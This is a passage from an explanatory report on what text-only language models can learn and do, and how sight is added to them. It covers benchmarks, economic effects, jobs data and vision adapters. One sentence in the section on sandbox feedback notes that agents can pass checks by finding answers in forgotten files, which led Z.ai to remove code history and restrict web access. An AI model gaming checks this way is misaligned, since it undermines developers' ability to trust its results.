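DeepSeek also released an experimental version of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, that takes images, which allows a closer comparison. According to The Geek's Russian news item *DeepSeek представила новую V4-Flash-Vision-Exp*, DeepSeek claims that this version performs as well as the original on text tasks. If so, adding images neither helped nor harmed the model's work with text. The newer V4.1-Flash also takes images, and DeepSeek (2026) says it beats V4-Pro with about a third of the parameters. But V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture, new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning, so the images may not have contributed to the improvement.

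Text-only training is clearly enough to bring a model close to the best models on tasks posed in text. The same model might have done better if it had also been trained on images.

### Learning from a program that answers back

A model without sensors can still get feedback on whether its output is correct, for example when it writes a function that sorts a list of dates.

1. The model writes the code, which is just text.
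2. Another program runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where mistakes do no damage.
3. The sandbox sends back more text, such as the sorted list or an error message naming the faulty line.
4. The model takes this as new input and corrects the code.

Within a single conversation, the model's parameters stay the same, so it may make the same mistake tomorrow. Reinforcement learning makes the lesson last. The method DeepSeek used for V4 is called group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. When a program can check the result, the reward can simply be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

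advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to be hard enough that some attempts fail but easy enough that some pass.

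DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. A robotics company would need a huge number of robots, or a good simulator, to gather physical experience at that rate.

The same loop works for mathematical proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check every step. In DeepSeek's tests, V4 could call the Lean checker and a search tool up to 500 times while working on a proof, so it could try a step, see any error and try something else.

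This kind of feedback teaches a model to do whatever passes the check. An agent can pass by finding the answer in a forgotten file instead of working it out, so Z.ai removed the record of past code changes from some of its test machines and restricted which websites the agent could reach. Someone also has to be able to write the check. A program can test whether dates are in order, but to test whether a knot will hold when wet, it needs a sensor, a person to report the result, or a trustworthy simulation of wet rope.

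### Reading about experiments and doing them

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge. The lowest is association, or what you can infer about one thing from observing another. The second is intervention, or knowing what will happen if you change something. The highest is counterfactuals, or knowing what would have happened if something had been different.

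Suppose a website has a safe mode, which engineers mostly switch on when they expect trouble. The site's log covers 100 busy hours and 100 quiet ones.

| | Safe mode on | Safe mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | 32 crashes in 80 hours | 10 crashes in 20 hours |
| Quiet hours | 1 crash in 20 hours | 8 crashes in 80 hours |
| All hours | 33 crashes in 100 hours | 18 crashes in 100 hours |

Safe mode lowers the crash rate from 50% to 40% in busy hours and from 10% to 5% in quiet hours, even though the totals alone suggest that it causes crashes. If traffic is the only other thing that matters, leaving safe mode on for all 200 hours would give about 45 crashes, and leaving it off would give about 60. In Pearl's notation, the totals show P(crash | safe mode), the chance of a crash when safe mode happens to be on. An engineer deciding whether to switch it on needs P(crash | do(safe mode)),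 the chance of a crash if the engineer switches it on.

Pearl's central point is that we can't use data from one level to answer questions on a higher level without extra assumptions about what causes what. Text can give a language model information from the second level, even though the model learns by predicting text, which looks like pure association, the lowest level. For example, an engineer's report that crashes fell after she switched safe mode on at random contains second-level information.

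Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much a system can learn from second-hand experience in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert, who first experimented to find out which variables affected which and then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents first acted for themselves, after training, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Language models trained only to predict the next word could also learn an experimental strategy from a few written examples, if the examples included explanations.

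Reading can therefore teach a system how to experiment, but the agents still needed to be able to intervene when they met a new problem. A text-only model with a sandbox can intervene without a body. Ma and Narayanan also consider a body unnecessary for causal understanding.

Digital environments have an advantage even over physical laboratories for testing counterfactuals, because a sandbox can sometimes come close to rerunning the past with one decision changed. DeepSeek's system, for example, saves snapshots of the computer and logs every command with its result. An engineer could restore the state just before a crash, switch on safe mode and run the rest again. The result is reliable as long as everything that matters was inside the sandbox.

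### Mathematics

Mathematics should suit a system without sensors better than almost any other subject, because a program can check a proof completely. It also provides the most direct evidence from text-only models. DeepSeek reports that V4 scored 120 out of 120 on the problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard examination for university students, using a great deal of computing but no images. The model first drafted solutions in ordinary language and discarded those that failed its own checks. It then used the rest to guide its writing of proofs in Lean.

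Models that accept images have the highest scores on research-level math problems. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化* reports 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The two percentages are not quite comparable because Epoch had since corrected errors in the collection and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. FrontierMath scores depend only on final answers, so even a perfect score would not prove that the reasoning was sound.

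Full proofs are a better test. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model that it had not made public in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October 2026. Many come with Lean proofs. The rest depend on human readers, and OpenAI says that results without a Lean version could contain errors. The Next Web reports that the release includes a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem about geometric shapes defined by equations, for one special family of these shapes. That proof did not follow the standard procedure. Even for the checked proofs, someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, because Lean only checks that the proof is correct for the statement as written.

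Astra's score is weak evidence about text-only training, because Astra may have learned some of its geometry from pictures. V4's mathematics results make it unlikely that pictures are essential, at least up to the level of a very hard exam. There is no equally good evidence for text-only models at research level.

### ARC-AGI-3

A model that does well in mathematics can still do badly at simple games. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving a longstanding problem in graph theory, and says it was puzzled that the model did so badly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

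ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. A person sees coloured shapes on a square screen. The game server sends a program the same screen as a grid of at most 64 by 64 numbers, each representing one of 16 colours, and the program replies with a move or the coordinates of a click. A full screen is at most 4,096 numbers, which fits easily into a text message.

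The score depends on efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model scores 25%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower a model's score.

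| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Gemini had the best score when the benchmark came out. In an April revision of ARC Prize's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, only slightly higher. These failures had little to do with perception. With software written for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game, so it could evidently handle the grid. But with the same kind of help, it scored zero on an unfamiliar game.

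Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from changing the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the rules again on each move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material when it got too long, and the model scored 38.3%, nearly five times the official score. OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title, so its own starting figure must have been higher, perhaps because it used a different selection of games.

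Astra's two scores also differ because of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Neither harness gave Astra a better view of the game, so nearly all of the shortfall came from what it could carry over from one move to the next. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter score better shows what Astra can do when its memory works as OpenAI intended.

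With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A system can apparently explore an unfamiliar space, then form and test a theory of it, while receiving only numbers and outputting only moves.

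Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the gains. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The model improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. When one of the Witness games combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account, reports that the model scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter, which is not a substantive improvement on the earlier 99.9%. It also reports that Tufa Labs won a separate competition on the benchmark with 72.56%, using a system that runs offline.

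All the models in the table can take images, so although they received the games as numbers, they had probably learned about shapes from pictures too. The missing experiment is to give the same grids to a text-only model with an equally good memory. The games are also more forgiving than the physical world because they wait for the player's next move, while a cup sliding off a table keeps moving as the system decides what to do.

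### Where words work badly

Larger grids are harder to handle as text. When a grid is written out row by row, a cell's neighbour on the right is the next number, but its neighbour below is ten numbers later in a 10-by-10 grid and 64 numbers later in a 64-by-64 grid. A sighted person sees both neighbours at a glance, whereas a model has to work out the vertical connection from positions in the list.

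*Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested language models on grids written as text, with tasks such as finding words, estimating distances and sliding tiles. The models did moderately well on small grids, but their accuracy fell by an average of 42.7% as the grids grew. Astra's results show that at least one newer model has largely overcome this weakness for the kind of grid in ARC-AGI-3. They don't show whether the improvement came from images, reinforcement learning or model size.

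Models also have trouble reasoning about physical situations described in words. The physics problems in *PHYBench* (2025) describe a set-up, such as an arrangement of balls and strings, and ask for a formula. The solver has to work out the direction of each force before doing any algebra. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, got 36.9% right, compared with 61.9% for human experts. The models tested on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions also had particular trouble with rotated shapes and imagined postures. Nearly all of these models are at least a year old, so their scores are better evidence of which kinds of problem are hard to solve through words than of what current models can do.

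Tasks that take place entirely on a computer also remain difficult. ASCII.jp reports that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software work and similar jobs. A low score on a spatial test therefore doesn't prove that a missing sense is the cause. The task may be difficult because it is long or because small mistakes lead to failure.

A digital environment can also make up for some of what a system can't picture. To turn a figure 7 by 45 degrees, a model can write down the coordinates of its corners and run a short program that moves each point (x, y) to

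(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

with θ set to 45 degrees. It can treat balls and strings in much the same way, by writing a simulation and reading off the forces. The plumber's case is harder, because a simulation of a tap contains only what somebody has put into it, and no calculation will reveal how badly the nut has corroded.

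## How much could an AI without a body change society?

Text-only models come close to the best systems on tasks posed in text. How much they could change society depends on how much work can be posed that way. Accountants and translators already receive and return most of their work through a screen, so an AI could take it over without a robot. For jobs that need hands, the AI could give instructions to people. It could also speed up research, including research on AI and robots, which might later allow robots to do the physical work instead.

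### How much work happens on a screen?

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gives the best-known estimate, made in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a US government database of surveys about what workers do, and ruled out any occupation that involves, for example, daily work outdoors or a lot of driving. That left 37% of US jobs, which pay about 46% of wages. The share was 100% for computer and mathematical jobs, 5% for doctors, nurses and similar professions, and zero for construction.

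Even a very intelligent text-only system could do fewer than the 37% of US jobs that Dingel and Neiman estimate people can do from home. That figure is an upper bound even for people. It counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and counting none of them would lower the total by about six percentage points. When Dingel and Neiman classified the occupations by their own judgment instead, they got 32%.

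The estimate also reflects where a job can be done, regardless of the kind of information it involves. An architect working from home looks at drawings, and a teacher working from home watches faces on a video call. A black-box AGI might be able to work with the drawings if somebody sent them, but a text-only system couldn't.

However, many jobs outside the 37% include some paperwork. A builder has to be on site but also writes quotations and orders materials. *Consequences of automating remote work*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Matthew Barnett, therefore looks at individual tasks rather than whole jobs. GPT-4o labelled 34% of the tasks in O*NET as remote, but in only 13% of occupations were the five most important tasks all remote. An AI without a body would take over parts of many jobs but relatively few whole jobs. The 34% includes tasks that involve drawings and video calls, so the share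 for text alone must be lower.

The share of jobs that can be done from home is smaller in poorer countries. Dingel and Neiman estimate it at below 25% in Mexico and Turkey, and above 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom.

### Other people's hands

An AI could get physical work done through people, just as an architect can put up a building without laying a brick. The man with the leaking tap already does the looking and handling for the program. A company could organise a whole warehouse this way, with a program that plans the day and sends each worker the next instruction by phone.

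The time needed for physical work limits the benefit. Suppose a plumber spends 90 minutes on each call: 30 driving, 30 working out the fault and doing the paperwork, and 30 using tools. If an AI saves the middle 30 minutes by questioning the customer beforehand, ordering the right part and writing the invoice, the plumber can fit three calls into the time two used to take. Serving a fourth customer in that time would still require another plumber.

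An AI could try to coach beginners into becoming plumbers. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices did laboratory work no better with language models than with the internet alone, which is discouraging, although a better model might help more. For now, an AI could probably accomplish the most by working with people who already have the skill and lack only the plan or the diagnosis.

### The bottleneck

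The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Suppose 37% of all working time goes on remote work, an AI makes that part instantaneous, and everything else takes as long as before. A product that used to need 100 hours of work now needs 63, so the same number of working hours can produce

1 / (1 − 0.37) = 1 / 0.63 ≈ 1.6

times as much. That would be an enormous gain, but it is a limit. Making remote work only ten times faster already raises output by a factor of 1.5, and making it a hundred times faster raises it by 1.58. After that, a cleverer AI adds almost nothing if it just does the same tasks.

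Even the factor of 1.6 holds only if everyone whose office job disappears moves into the work that remains. If they retire instead, the hours spent building, nursing and driving don't increase, and in an economy that needs office work and physical work in fixed proportions, output doesn't rise at all.

| What happens once remote work is instantaneous | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| None of the displaced workers take up other work | 1.0 |
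| Half of them do | 1.3 |
| All of them do | 1.6 |
| All of them do, and reorganisation turns a third of the other work into remote work | 2.4 |
| All of them do, and machines take over nine-tenths of the other work | 16 |

The fourth row has precedents. Banks have replaced many branch visits with an app, and some doctor's visits have become phone calls. Better planning can also make some physical work unnecessary, as when replacing a worn washer early avoids having to repair the floor. But most of the possible gain is in the last row, which needs machines that can do physical work, and the AI could contribute by designing them.

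### Can more office work make up for less physical work?

Fixed proportions are too strict an assumption, because people can often replace some of one kind of work with more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. When σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output no matter how plentiful the other becomes. That limit disappears when σ is above 1.

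Epoch AI illustrates the difference with two industries that machines transformed. Farming became so productive that it shrank to 1–2% of the US economy, because people wanted only so much more food. Textiles also became far cheaper to make, but the industry grew into a key part of the British economy. σ determines whether remote work will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, or grow, as textiles did.

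Epoch AI uses a standard formula for output Y, where R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of other work:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

A is the general level of technology, and α is the initial share of remote work, here 34%. In the pessimistic scenario, σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and the term with R approaches zero as remote work becomes unlimited. If N stays the same and both kinds of work are measured relative to today, output rises by a factor of 1/0.66, or about 1.5. Epoch AI also assumes that half the displaced workers move to other work, which raises N from 66% to 83% of the workforce. Together, these changes raise output by a factor of about 1.9, close to the doubling of GDP in the article. In the optimistic scenario, σ is 10, and GDP grows more than tenfold once there is 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work. Over ten years, GDP would grow by about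 7% a year in the pessimistic scenario and over 25% a year in the optimistic one.

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on σ, and there is little evidence that it is high. Epoch AI relies partly on data from the pandemic, when about a third of US workers shifted to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. *Comment on Barnett 2025* replies that the tasks that moved home were the ones best suited to it, so the shift is weak evidence about other tasks, and that government stimulus supported output. It also rejects 0.5 as a lower bound for σ because it comes from a loose comparison with how people trade off food against other goods.

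The pandemic is also a poor test because office workers changed where they worked, while many nurses, farmers and drivers carried on as before. A lesson by video call is evidence that teaching can happen remotely, but not that more teaching could make up for fewer farmers. Epoch AI accepts that the shift may have done little economic harm because far more work can happen remotely than people thought, and replies that AI could then take over more of it. That is true, but a larger remote share would only raise the ceiling on output. If 60% of work were remote and σ were 0.5, the ceiling would be 2.5 times current output before anyone changed jobs.

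### Faster research and the last weak links

Doubling output would be a one-time gain. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to speed up the discovery of new methods, including ways to automate the physical tasks that limit everything else.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models this process by treating the economy as a chain of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) below 1. If the output of every task but one were infinite, total output would still be only as large as the output of that one task, known in the paper as a weak link.

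Applied to US history, the model implies that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth came mainly from using machines for more tasks, because machines improve much faster than people do. An AI that only keeps getting better at office work would therefore add less to growth than hoped, but one that also helps engineers automate tasks such as plumbing could add more.

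Jones and Tonetti assume that automation also helps research, so new ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more new ideas. Even so, if AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In their extreme case, in which the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are not a literal forecast, but the timing is informative because incomes explode only when the last weak links are gone.

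These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Other economists expect AI to have little effect in the near term. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply in which Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.7. Over ten years, those rates would raise productivity by about 1% and 7%.

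Research also has weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a computer can invert a matrix extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AGI could presumably make that choice too, but it would still have to wait for a chemical reaction or a clinical trial. In mathematics it would hardly have to wait for anything. AI research is closer to mathematics, though it needs chips and electricity. Robotics research involves more waiting, as chemistry does, because somebody has to build and test the robots.

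In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but expects automation to come earlier, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. In the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario discussed in the post, growth reaches 13% by then. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

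The economists seem right that the bottlenecks exist, since advice alone can't do physical work. Their dates are less convincing, because they infer the pace of future automation from decades in which people did nearly all the research, and an AGI would change that. Harm could also arrive sooner than the gains. Jones warns that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage, for instance if somebody uses an AI to hack the financial system, which wouldn't require robots.

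### How agents do on real freelance jobs

Both sides are arguing about an AI that can do all remote work, and current systems are far from that. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

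The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results from July 2026. Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The record rose from about 6 of the 240 projects to about 38. Better models don't explain all of this increase, because the agents also worked under better conditions. The original tests allowed $30 of computing per project, while Fable 5 had up to $150 and could revise its work in response to a second agent's criticism. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page ranks Fable 5 first but lists no GPT-6 model, so the best current system may score higher.

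None of these scores came from a text-only system. The newer agents operate graphical programs by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. Much of the work is also visual, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating an advertisement for a tree-care company. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no textures.

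The success rate did not fall as projects got longer, unlike in programming tests. Agents still could not do some jobs that take a professional little time. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and trying out a real-time video game, both of which depend on following sound or movement closely. These are only two examples, but they fit the idea that weak perception holds agents back in some remote work.

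The index is much less informative about an AI that works only with text, because written work makes up a small part of it and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to clients. GLM-5.3, which doesn't accept images, was rated slightly above Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's version of OpenAI's test of office work. But Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that OpenAI chose self-contained tasks that need little background knowledge, and real clients rarely set tasks like that.

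*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing text work by itself, using more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. AI improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few of them. If that continues, workers in text-based jobs should get more warning than an abrupt breakthrough would give them, though perhaps not enough to retrain.

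### Jobs so far

The freelance market is a good place to look for early effects, because clients can stop hiring writers without dismissing anyone. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, collects figures for Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms. In a count of more than 2.2 million projects from 2025, postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, with writing down 32% and translation down 20%. Upwork's managers said that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, but the market as a whole also fell by 19.1%, and part of that decline could have causes other than AI.

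Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average income per contract fell by 13%. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, emphasises that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both findings can be true if AI projects pay more than other projects but less than they used to. OpenAI and Upwork both have a commercial interest in presenting AI work favourably.

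The wider labour market has changed much less. According to Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025, although the number of jobs also fell slightly. Companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of the year, according to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is under 0.1% of American workers, and companies may be blaming AI for some cuts caused by falling sales because it makes them look better.

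Young workers are the main exception. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds no economy-wide displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. That gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing workers, which would also explain why so little of the effect appears in layoff counts. The comparison can't prove that AI is the cause, since something else may have affected the same occupations.

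Employment figures also cannot isolate the effect of text-only systems, because the flagship chatbots people use at work accept images too. But a client who uses AI instead of paying someone to write product descriptions or translate contracts has little need for it to process images.

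## How is sight added to a language model, and does it improve other thinking?

A language model works on vectors, so it can take in a picture if another component first turns the picture into vectors it can use. Developers can add this ability to a model that has already learned from text, or train a single model on text and images from the start. The owners of a finished black-box AGI would have to add it afterwards.

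### From photograph to word vectors

Suppose the man with the leaking tap uploads a photograph and asks where the water is coming from. In the usual add-on design, the photograph reaches the language model like this:

1. A vision encoder, a network that has already learned from images, cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and high, with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches.
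2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. This vector can also reflect the surrounding patches, so a bit of grey metal can come out as part of a spout.
3. A small projection converts each of these vectors into one of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The simplest kind is linear, z = Wv + b, where v is the encoder's vector, z is the converted one, and training sets the numbers in W and b.
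4. The language model receives the converted vectors followed by the word vectors of the man's question, and predicts an answer one word at a time, as it always does. The converted vectors don't have to match any actual word.

At first the projection produces nonsense. Developers train it on images with captions, adjusting W and b so that the language model gives a higher probability to the words of the right caption. They can stop there and leave the language model frozen, with its own parameters unchanged. More often they then adjust the language model as well, using questions about images.

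*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes an early system of this kind, which kept the language model frozen but trained the encoder to suit it. Its success is weak evidence of what the language model had already learned, because the encoder could have learned to supply whatever was missing.

### Two frozen models and a linear map

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze both the image encoder and the language model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and had trained only on text. They trained only a linear projection from the encoder's output to GPT-J's input. For one encoder, this projection was a grid of 3,072 by 4,096 numbers, or about 12.6 million, roughly 0.2% of the size of GPT-J. After the projection was trained on about 3 million captioned images, GPT-J could describe new pictures about as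 well as a comparable system in which training had adjusted both models.

A linear projection can do little more than rotate, stretch or flatten an arrangement of vectors. If the encoder puts squirrels close to rabbits and far from buses, the projection can pass that on, but GPT-J can't learn from it that squirrels and rabbits are both furry. GPT-J must already have learned from text an arrangement of animals and vehicles that roughly matched the encoder's. Training on captions linked parts of that arrangement to pictures, much as naming a few colour cards would be enough to match colour words to colours.

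How well the image encoder's representations matched the language model's depended on how the encoder was trained. Merullo and colleagues tested this with pictures of 50 kinds of animal.

| Encoder | What it had learned from | Captions that named the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 43% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 13% |
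| Untrained network | Nothing | 0.4% |

BEIT learned by predicting hidden parts of images, without any words. When GPT-J named the wrong animal using BEIT's vectors, its answer was about as close to the right one as its wrong answers with the other encoders. It might call a squirrel a rabbit, but probably not a whale. BEIT's vectors made GPT-J worse at answering questions about pictures. Given four worked examples, it got 32% right with the vectors and 37% with no picture.

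Training on text alone and training on images alone lead to similar broad categories, which agrees with the studies of whether language and vision models converge. Much of the finer match came from people's captions and labels. GPT-J captioned images about as well with BEIT as with CLIP after BEIT was trained further on category labels. Even these captions may overstate what GPT-J could see, since a model that recognises a beach may add a sandcastle only because people often mention the two together.

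### People who gained sight late

The philosopher William Molyneux asked Locke a similar question in the seventeenth century. If a man born blind could tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gained his sight, could he tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought he couldn't.

Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2011 with five young people in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth until surgeons treated them. Within two days of the operation, each examined a shape like a toy building block and then picked out the same shape from a pair. They got 98% right when they felt both the first shape and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the first shape and had to find it by sight, they got only 58% right, where guessing would have given 50%.

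They could tell the shapes apart by sight and knew them by touch, but they couldn't yet connect the two. Those who later retook the test did much better, in one case after only five days.

This is like having a working encoder and a working language model with no projection between them. It also shows that structure alone isn't always enough to connect two senses. A block with three studs and a notch has many features that could have revealed the match between sight and touch, but the newly sighted children didn't work it out from those. They needed experience of seeing and touching the same things, and then they learned fast.

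That result is encouraging for anyone who plans to add senses to an AI later, but five people are a small sample, and they were connecting sight with touch, not with words. A child who watches her own hands also gets matching sights and sensations all day, whereas a projection has to learn from whatever captions people have written.

### Giving sight to a very large text-only model

GPT-J is very small by current standards. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on GLM-5.2, a text-only model from Z.ai with 743 billion parameters. They took an encoder from another company's model and trained only a projection of about 50 million parameters. They trained it first on 131,072 conversations about images, then with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems presented only as images.

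The table shows GLM's scores, in per cent, with and without the images that belonged to the questions.

| Test | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| Basic visual tasks with one image (BLINK) | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| Basic visual tasks with several images (BLINK) | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

GLM scored 42.3% without seeing anything, so a score on a visual benchmark can't be taken as a measure of sight alone. Adding sight raised the score by 14.5 points. The largest gain, 24 points, was in judging where things are in relation to each other. With sight, GLM did 14 points worse at comparing how dark two surfaces really are, and Lee and colleagues think its reasoning overrode better first guesses.

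Sight barely helped when a question came with several images. The projection had trained on one image at a time, and 44.5% of GLM's responses to these questions contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% without the images. More training can fix some of this. After the projection trained on 1,000 examples of finding the same point in two pictures, with GLM still frozen, accuracy on that task rose from 26% to 56%. GLM evidently could make such comparisons once the projection gave it the right details.

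A larger language model helps only up to a point. In the Qwen3 family, the score on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% with 4 billion parameters to 45.3% with 14 billion, then fell to 43.4% with 32 billion. GLM-5.2 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, two unrelated and much larger models, scored 56.8% and 56.9%. The limit could come from the task, as Lee and colleagues conclude from this near-tie, or just as easily from the encoder, which was the same for all these models.

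The results come from a preprint by researchers at Baseten, which has a commercial interest in the method. But GLM-5.2 is close to a real example of the system this report discusses, and it needed only a small add-on to answer many questions about pictures.

### Text and images from the beginning

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, studied the alternative by training 457 models, nearly all on text and images together from scratch. Some had a separate vision encoder, while others took in the patches almost directly. The researchers measured each model's loss, L, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and compared it with the amount of computing, C. For both designs the best models followed

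L ∝ C^(−0.049)

so ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. The exponent for GPT-3, which learned from text alone, was −0.048. Mixing in images therefore hardly changes how fast a model improves with more computing. The design without an encoder needed fewer parameters for the same result and trained faster.

Shukor and colleagues also compared models trained from scratch with models built on a language model of about a billion parameters, already trained on over 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of mixed data. On plain text, and on documents that mix text with pictures, they might need up to 1 trillion tokens to catch up.

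Training on text first therefore gives a model a long but temporary head start. Shukor and colleagues conclude that training on everything from scratch may take less compute to reach a given level. That would be true for a developer who has neither kind of model yet. A developer with a strong text-only model has already done the text training, so adding sight would probably take much less compute than starting again. The largest models in the main comparison had only about 4 billion parameters, so the head start might not disappear as quickly in a model the size of GLM-5.2.

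### Which text prepares a model to see?

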